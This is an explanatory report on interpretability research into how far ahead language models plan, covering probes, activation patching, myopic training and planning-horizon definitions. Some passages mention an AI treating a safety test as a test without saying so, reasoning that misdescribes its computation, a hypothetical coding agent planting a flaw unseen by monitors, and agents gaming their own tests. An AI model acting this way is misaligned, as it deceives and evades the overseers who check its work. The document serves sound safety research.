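# How far ahead language models plan: the interpretability evidence and its use for measuring planning horizons

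## How a model that writes one word at a time can look ahead

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT write their answers this way, adding each token to the text and then running again on the longer text to choose the next. A model does not have to determine how a sentence will end before starting it. But researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, can sometimes work out later words from the numbers inside a model before those words appear, and can sometimes change the words by changing the numbers. Their findings bear on the AI safety question of how far ahead a given model plans and whether anyone could measure that.

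### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist mainly of a stack of layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model splits the prompt into tokens, and each token has one position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. At first this vector encodes little more than the identity of the token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. Later layers add information computed from the context. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. A ten-token prompt in a forty-layer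 model produces four hundred activations.

Attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update the vector at each position. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "Dallas" can draw on "capital" but not on "is". MLPs work within a single position and compute something new from what attention has brought there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program converts these scores to probabilities, then picks the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token.

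A single forward pass can hold several steps of reasoning. Answering the Dallas prompt in steps requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both steps inside the model, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also found a more direct route to the answer operating alongside these steps.

When the model moves on to the token after "Austin", the activations from earlier tokens are still available. New text cannot change them, because attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. The rest of the text can therefore draw on whatever the layers computed at "Dallas", and look-ahead, where it exists, depends on these stored activations. However, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a calculation that stays entirely in activations cannot have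 more successive steps than the model has layers. A chain of thought, meaning reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, avoids this limit because each written token enters again at the first layer. It also leaves a record that people can read.

### What next-token training rewards

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text. The loss at a position is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to lower the sum of the losses over all positions. Training can therefore favour a computation early in a text that helps the model predict tokens much later.

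Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote this out. Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the loss at position j, and let θ<sub>i</sub> stand for the weights as the model uses them at position i (in practice the weights are the same everywhere). For a text of n positions, the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=i}^{n}\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

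When j equals i, the term improves the prediction of the next token, and when j is larger, it adjusts the computation at position i to improve a later prediction.

The formula allows a model to prepare for later tokens but doesn't show how much preparation happens. Earlier studies had found information about later tokens in activations, and Wu and colleagues set out two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useful only for later tokens. Under "breadcrumbs", the information helps with the next token and happens to be useful for later ones too. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", deleting every term in which j is larger than i, and compared their loss with that of models trained in the ordinary way.

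The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead should help. The model receives a stream of random numbers. At each position it must usually return the current number x, but with probability p it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer model is unlikely to manage ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position as the numbers arrive and add them up when the sum is needed. With p at 0.3, ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26. The ordinarily trained models prepared ahead even with p at 0.01, when about nine in ten of the stored sines are never used.

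The result was much weaker for ordinary language. In GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, myopic training raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the improvement that comes from context, and breadcrumbs account for most of that improvement. In a series of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, however, myopic training raised the loss more as the models got larger, and Wu and colleagues judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible at the largest size.

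*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger effect in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which is surprising if the effect grows with model size. The studies used different texts and methods. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient at a later point in the attention calculation, so even the weights that package an activation for later positions learn nothing from those positions. This stricter cut may explain part of the difference in results.

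Rofin and colleagues also describe a route to look-ahead that involves no preparation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that training rewards at one position also runs at others, even where it doesn't help predict the next token. In a separate test, they trained a simple predictor on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to guess tokens up to five places ahead. The parts of an activation that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to these guesses than the parts that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the view that information about later tokens is a by-product of predicting the next one. The result is an average over many positions in general text and covers only short distances, so a model could still prepare at the few places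 where a task demands it, such as the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet. But when a researcher reads a later word out of an early activation, breadcrumbs are the first explanation to rule out.

None of these experiments covers training after pretraining. Developers also train chatbots and agents by reinforcement learning, which can reward a complete answer or a finished task. The training signal for early tokens then depends on an outcome that may come thousands of tokens later.

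### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. Wu and colleagues used probes on their sine-adding models. After the first layer, a probe could recover the sine of the current number, which the model did not need for its answer at that position. After the second layer, probes could also recover the sines of the ten preceding numbers. The model must have computed the sine, because the raw number x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated and a weighted sum of the input could not have produced it.

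Natural text seldom offers such a guarantee, and a powerful probe may learn to solve the problem on its own. Even if the probe accurately reads information about future tokens from the model, that doesn't show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting this way requires no planning.

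A probe also finds only what its maker chose to look for. To find a wider range of concepts, researchers search for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They look for directions rather than single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so their representations have to overlap.

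Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to separate the concepts again. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a mixture of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and it learns the dictionary by trying to rebuild the original activation from the mixture. A transcoder does a related job for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and learns to predict the MLP's output in two steps:

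$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{predicted output} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The function f is simple and fixed, while training fits the matrices W and the offsets b. Training also pushes most entries of z to zero on any given input. Each entry is the strength of one feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest and the tokens it makes more likely. They switch a feature off by setting its entry to zero, then see how this affects the output.

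Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoder only approximates the model, and their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some researchers now doubt that learned features are necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in roughly 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of the causal evidence on planning still rests on learned features, however, and it will miss a plan if no feature represents the planned word.

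To test whether a model uses the information that a probe or feature picks out, researchers intervene on the model's activations. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from a different prompt and check whether the output changes accordingly. Lindsey and colleagues did this with features. They ran the capital-city prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using its representation of Texas, the swap would not have changed its answer.

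Steering is a less specific method, in which the researcher adds a vector to an activation, at a chosen strength, to push the output in some direction. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it found. While the model was processing the question, they added a vector for the word "lightning". The model wrote the word at the point where it had to name the thought, rather than at the start of its answer, so a change at one position had determined a token much later in the text. The vector's strength matters when interpreting such results, because a strong enough vector can force a word that the model would never have produced otherwise. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, needed larger changes when they replaced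 Texas with something other than a US state.

### Why the planning horizon matters

Human overseers and most monitoring software read a model's text, so they can't see a plan that exists only in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen say they study planning because unwritten plans could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. Reading the model's chain of thought helps only to the extent that it matches the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a harmless example of a mismatch. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one, but inside the model one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out the last digit.

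Other cases are less harmless. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that trains copies of a model to put its activations into words. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was treating the situation as a test, though it never wrote that it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the tool also produces false statements, which usually have the right theme but the wrong details, so the 16% estimate needs corroboration by other means.

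The other reason comes from proposals to limit what powerful AI systems aim at. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that people could plausibly get the benefits of superintelligent AI without building strategically aware agents with long horizons. *Bounded AI might be viable* argues for systems whose possible effects people can reliably reason about. A system with limited aims would have a goal confined to one task and a short period. If asked to repair a program, it would try to get it working that afternoon and would do nothing in order to affect how things stood a month later.

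*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon among its safety measures and describes a way to train for it, in which no update to the model depends on outcomes beyond a set point. In one example, developers avoid training an agent on writing tests and writing code together, so that it isn't rewarded for writing tests that its own code will easily pass. This method reduces performance somewhat. It is also called myopic training, but it limits how far rewards reach across the steps of a task, whereas Wu and colleagues cut the link between one token position and another.

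Someone would then have to check that the training had worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still have no reliable way to train intended behaviour into AI systems or to explain why a system gave a particular output. Good behaviour during the task would not show that the training had worked either, because a system whose only goal was to repair a program and a system whose goal was to stay in use for years could both repair the program well and give the same explanation for doing so.

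## What counts as planning, and which horizon is meant

A language model can have a long planning horizon under one definition of planning and none under another. Some published definitions require only that a probe can predict later text from earlier activations. Others require that the model holds a particular word in advance and chooses the preceding words to fit it. AI researchers also use "horizon" for at least four quantities, only one of which is a distance measured from a model's activations.

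### Definitions, from weakest to strictest

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses the least demanding definition of planning. Under its decodability hypothesis, a model plans at the scale of a paragraph, for example, if someone can decode information about the next paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it. Any method that reconstructs the coming text better than chance is enough. Researchers can test this without first settling whether a language model plans the way a person does. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A complex probe may infer a nonexistent plan from correlations in the text, and a probe's failure does not show that the model has no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses much the same standard, treating activations that predict later numbers in a sequence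 as a sign of forward planning.

Even when a probe predicts what comes next, a person reading the same text could often guess it too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares probes on a model's activations with predictors that saw only the story so far. In stories by four open models, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did, but they beat both main text predictors only for the next event. Requiring the probes to beat the text predictors thus cut the horizon from at least four events to one. A better text predictor might cut it further because, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, the text itself may contain the same information as the activations.

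*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) adds a causal test to probing in its study of rhyming couplets. It defines a model as having a "planning-compatible representation" at a given position and layer if a probe can recover the coming rhyme word substantially better there than at other positions. The model has a "causally active planning site" there if swapping in the activation from a prompt with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme. A model can have the first without the second, because attention may copy information about the rhyme to the end of a line without any later computation using it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but swapping the activation there hardly affected the rhyme.

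The words in between come into the definition of Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that meets two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** when they multiply the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, a later word of the output is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model write on, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears.

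They call it improvisation if a feature encodes the later word but affects the output only when that word is due. They label a case "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The model has planned if its representation of "accountant" causes it to write both words. They require the context to suit the later word because removing a feature may change the intervening words without showing that the model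 wrote them to prepare for it.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two terms differently. Forward planning means creating an early representation that encodes properties of the goal word, and backward planning means using that representation to generate the words before the goal word. The paper calls planning "successful" only when the representation helps cause the goal word and the intervening words make that word more likely. A finding of "forward planning" is therefore a causal claim under Hanna and Ameisen's definition but not necessarily under this one.

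### Three hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen test the idea of planning on a model that always prints the same token, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". In the sentence, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", before it writes "is". The definitions give these verdicts, if Ma and Rui's are extended from rhymes to other text:

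| Criterion | Same token every time | 0, 2, 4, 6 | "Austin" at "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later text is decodable | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Decodable better than from the text alone | No plan | No plan | Depends on the text predictor |
| Decodable better here than at other positions | No plan | No plan | Unclear |
| Causally active site | No plan | Plan | Plan |
| Future-token encoding and precursor influence | Can't say | Possibly a plan | No plan |
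| Forward and backward conditions | No plan | No plan | No plan |

A probe on the model that repeats itself predicts later words correctly at any distance, so the decodability hypothesis, read literally, gives this model an unlimited horizon. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the model's usual output solves the problem, because the baseline would be right just as often. Patching finds nothing, because there is no other run in which the model was going to produce a different word. Nainani and colleagues would exclude the case because the later word has already appeared.

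Counting is harder to rule out. A model might simply add two to the last number it reads. If an experimenter replaces its activation at "6" with one from a run that has reached 104, the model writes 106 and then, reading its own output, 108 and 110. The replacement changes numbers several places later, but only through the text the model writes, because the model never represented those later numbers in advance. An experimenter who checks only whether a later word changed would mistake this for planning.

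The two conditions of Nainani and colleagues may not exclude the counter either. If the model had a general feature for even numbers, 12 could be among that feature's highest-scoring tokens, and subtracting the feature could change 8 and 10 and make 12 disappear. Nainani and colleagues did find features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens was a future token and the others seemed unrelated to the task. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes the counter because it requires a representation of 12 that causes the model to write 8 and 10, whereas the counter writes 12 because it has just written 10.

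The Texas sentence satisfies the forward condition. If removing the early representation of "Austin" stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the representation helped cause that word. But it probably did not cause the model to write "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital, so the backward condition fails. Nainani and colleagues would label the case improvisation for the same reason.

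Patching would identify "Texas" as causally active, since swapping in the activation from "France" should produce "Paris". But the activation at "Texas" also carries the subject of the question, so replacing it is close to changing the prompt. The same is true of the last word in the first line of a couplet. Swapping its activation can change the rhyme because the model now has a different word to rhyme with, which is why Ma and Rui's results at the line break are more informative.

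These verdicts also don't match the distinction Wu and colleagues drew between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. The early "Austin" looks like pre-caching because it is useful only for a later token, but it isn't a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's standard. The early "accountant" is a plan by that standard, even though it helps to predict the very next token, "an", as a breadcrumb would.

### What a strict definition misses

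An intervention can fail even when the model plans. The researcher needs to know the target word, find a representation of it, and change that representation without damaging the text. The researcher must then judge whether the new context suits the word, which Hanna and Ameisen found hard to quantify. The model may also carry the information by more than one route. Maar and colleagues suspect this in two Gemma models, where changing the activation at the line break was somewhat less effective than changing it at the last word before the break. Decoding avoids most of these difficulties, so it will miss fewer plans.

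A strict definition also excludes some behaviour that an overseer would want to know about. Suppose a coding agent has decided to put a flaw in the last line of a program and writes every earlier line as it otherwise would have. Its representation of the flaw causes the flaw but doesn't affect the earlier lines, so the backward condition fails. In another example, researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer and it writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Maar and colleagues regard this as implicit planning, but Nainani and colleagues' rules classify it as "can't say" if the answer appears in the prompt.

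A weak definition makes almost any predictable text look planned. A monitor based on decodability alone would measure its longest horizons on the most repetitive output. Probes can also decode information that a model never uses. Decoding is therefore a reasonable way to search for possible plans but a poor way to confirm them. To claim that a model planned a particular word, a researcher should show that a representation of the word caused the model to produce it and shaped the text before it. Even this falls short of what people often mean by planning. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal and in what order, but a model could meet both of their conditions without comparing any alternatives.

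### Look-ahead distance and written plans

All of these definitions concern look-ahead distance, the number of tokens or steps between an activation and the later output it represents or causes. This distance depends on the unit used. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* tests distances of up to 172 tokens, or about 58 numbers, because commas and spaces are tokens too. Jung and colleagues count story events, each of which can run to several sentences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts an agent's actions. A look-ahead of five could therefore mean half a sentence, or five moves through an environment with written reasoning before each one.

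A plan that a model writes out can reach much further ahead than one held in its activations. Maar and colleagues call the first kind explicit and the second implicit. For example, a model can list ten steps for repairing a program, carry out the third, and then look back at the list to find the fourth. An explicit plan may cover an afternoon's work or several years, and the model doesn't need to hold all of it in its activations at once.

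In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap can be between how far a model's written procedure leads and how far ahead its activations hold the answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks that included deciding whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model counted in writing, and a probe for its final answer stayed near chance until it had counted the last digit.

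Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word even when the model has failed to prepare for it, so training penalizes poor planning only lightly. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes. On the digit task, this pressure did not produce long look-ahead, although writing out the steps is especially useful there. Without written reasoning, models did little better than chance, as one would expect if the calculation needs more successive steps than a forward pass allows.

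When a model writes out its reasoning, this may shorten the look-ahead that probes can find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes predicted an agent's next move better from activations recorded after its written reasoning, but predicted sequences of five or more moves better from activations recorded before it.

### Goal horizon

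A goal horizon is how far into the future the outcomes lie for whose sake a system acts. The nearest thing to a standard number for it comes from reinforcement learning, where designers often make later rewards count for less. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and train the agent to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

where r<sub>k</sub> is the reward k steps from now. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 the total is 100, so people say that the agent has a horizon of roughly 100 steps. This is not a cut-off. A reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37%. About 63% of the total weight falls within the first hundred steps.

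An agent trained this way need not look ahead. For example, an agent could learn to leave a maze by filling in a table with a score for every move from every square. During training, the reward at the exit gradually raises the scores of moves that lead towards it, including moves a hundred steps away. The trained agent then looks up its current square and takes the move with the highest score. It reaches the distant reward by habit, without representing any later square. A probe could still predict its route from its position, for the same reason that a probe could predict the counter's next few numbers.

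The reverse also occurs. A chess program can look many moves ahead, but its goal horizon ends with the game because nothing it does serves a purpose beyond that point.

The discount factor also describes the training, not necessarily the resulting system. An agent rewarded for outcomes within 100 steps might still learn a goal that extends further, or learn to react only to its immediate situation. For safety, the length of the goal horizon in hours matters less than whether it extends past the end of the task. A system might work on a task for a month and act only to complete it. Another might fix a bug in ten minutes so that people keep using the system the next day. That continued use is a post-task outcome, meaning a state of the world after the system has finished its task and handed over the work.

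### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known "time horizon" in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it measures ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

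$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are numbers fitted for each agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is e<sup>a/b</sup>, the value of t at which the curve crosses one half. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

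The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can act on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A given increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

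In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Performance also depends on the kind of task. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

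A week-long time horizon does not imply that a model looks a week ahead. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This requires a good record of the past, which an agent can keep in writing, but may require little look-ahead at any single step. The time horizon also does not measure goals, since two systems that succeed on the same tasks get the same time horizon even if they are pursuing different outcomes.

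## Reading upcoming words from current activations

To estimate look-ahead distance in tokens, researchers train a probe to guess a later token from a single activation. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a distance k. At k = 1 the probe guesses the token the model is about to write, and at k = 2 it guesses the one after that.
2. Let the model continue a large number of texts. At each position, save the activation from every layer, together with the token that appears k places later.
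3. Train a separate probe for each layer and each k.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts and compare it with a baseline that never sees the activations, such as always guessing the most common tokens.

The usual choice is a linear probe. It multiplies the activation h at position i by a matrix W and adds offsets b, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

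$$\hat{p}(x_{i+k}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights W and bias b to raise the probability of the tokens that appeared, while the model's weights stay fixed. The largest number of tokens ahead, k, at which the probe still beats the baseline estimates how far ahead the model's words can be read from its current activations. This estimate depends on the probe and the baseline as well as on the model.

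### The next four tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Future Lens* and knew of no earlier work with the same focus. They asked how well one activation of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, predicts the next four tokens. They trained linear probes on 100,000 positions in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, and tested every method on 1,000 more. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched GPT-J's top choice.

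One linear probe scores every token directly, as in the formula above. A second predicts the last-layer activation at the later position, then applies GPT-J's final matrix to get a token.

Pal and colleagues also used GPT-J itself as the decoder. They ran it on an unrelated prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the activation at the last token with the one under study, and let the model continue the text. If that activation came from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model might write "New York City". In the fixed-prompt version, they wrote the unrelated prompt themselves. In the learned-prompt version, they replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the original continuation.

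The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, direct to tokens | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe, through the last-layer activation | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

As a baseline for k = 2, Pal and colleagues used a bigram model, which predicts a token from the one before it using counts of token pairs in a large body of text. It was right 20.1% of the time. Both linear probes were more accurate, and the learned prompt's accuracy was more than double the baseline's.

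When GPT-J acted as the decoder, it also received the tokens between the activation and the target, so it had the first three tokens when guessing the fourth. The learned prompt's results therefore do not show that one activation holds four tokens almost as clearly as two. The extra context also probably explains why the fixed prompt does better at longer distances. The linear probes did not receive these tokens, and their accuracy roughly halved between k = 2 and k = 4.

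The learned prompt worked best on activations from the middle of the network, around layer 14, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. A researcher who looks only at the last layer may therefore miss much of the information about later tokens. Accuracy at k = 2 was 44% on names of several tokens, slightly below the overall figure, so the effect was not confined to these names, where one might expect it to be strongest.

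Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence. At k = 2, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that researchers can trust the readings when confidence is high. But confidence is also often high in stock phrases, which are easy to complete from their first words. The test may have overrepresented such phrases, because it included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

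### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui ran a similar test at longer distances, as a control for their work on rhyme. They had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them. A probe's prediction counted as correct if the right token was among its top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, no probe in any layer of any model did better than a unigram baseline, which is based only on how common each token is.

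A unigram baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the text. The models always chose their most likely token, so the text so far determined the eighth token, and anyone with a copy of the model could have found it by running the model eight times. The probe's failure means that the model had not yet computed the token, or represented it in a form that a linear probe could not learn to read.

The probe may also have had too little data. A linear probe that covers the whole vocabulary has about a billion weights for a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B. Judging by the size of their test set, Ma and Rui trained each probe on roughly 100,000 examples. With so few examples, a probe can learn common patterns but may miss weak or rare ones.

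The result is also an average over all positions in ordinary text. In rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better than probes at k = 8 on ordinary text. So a horizon measured on ordinary text could seriously understate how far ahead the same model encodes upcoming words when a task requires it.

### How a probe can mislead

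A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated:

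$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was much better at memorising random labels, but the two probes would have seemed equally informative from real-task accuracy alone.

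Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left real-task accuracy at 97.2%. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also helped with parts of speech when Hewitt and Liang chose the right settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

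Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. The same could happen in look-ahead studies, because a later word can often be guessed from the current word alone.

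*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the same paper had found it the most selective. The paper questions whether random labels measure the probe alone, since success on the control also depends on what the activations contain. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, low selectivity means that nobody can tell whether the probe exploited an irrelevant pattern, not that the information is missing.

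A good control matches the shortcut a probe might take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers studied beat their controls. The average margin was about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

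Look-ahead studies could do something similar by shuffling the later tokens among positions that have the same current token. A probe trained on the shuffled data could still learn that "City" often comes two places after "New", but it could learn nothing about the particular sentence. If a probe trained on the unshuffled data did better, the activation would have to contain more than the identity of the current token.

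Even if a probe can predict an upcoming word from an activation, that activation could contain only information available from the rest of the text. Jung and colleagues' text predictors test for this because they receive the same story as the model. Unigram and bigram baselines are much weaker, so probes that beat only those may be succeeding because the text is predictable.

Even a probe that beats every baseline does not show that the model uses the information. The transplants in *Future Lens* provide stronger evidence than a linear probe because GPT-J's own later layers turned the activation into words. But they did so in a different prompt, sometimes with specially trained vectors around the activation. In the original text, the model could have worked out the later words only when it reached them. To test this, a researcher would have to intervene on the model's activations while it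 processes the original text.

### Why the information is there

If a later word can be read from current activations, the model may have computed that information specifically for later use (pre-caching), or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). Wu and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training, which ruined performance on their sine-adding task but only slightly reduced GPT-2's performance on ordinary text.

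Wu and colleagues define a myopic model mathematically. The loss ℓ<sub>i</sub> at position i depends on the weights the model used at all earlier positions and on the weights it uses at i. The weights θ̃ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Only the last entry varies, so the weights must be optimal for predicting the next token, given past activations that the same weights produced. A myopic model can still use those activations, but it gets no reward for making them more useful.

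On natural text, the myopic GPT-2 had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use and the myopic model can use all its computation to predict the next token. Later in the passage, the myopic model had the higher loss, because the ordinary model could use information it had computed earlier to help predict later tokens.

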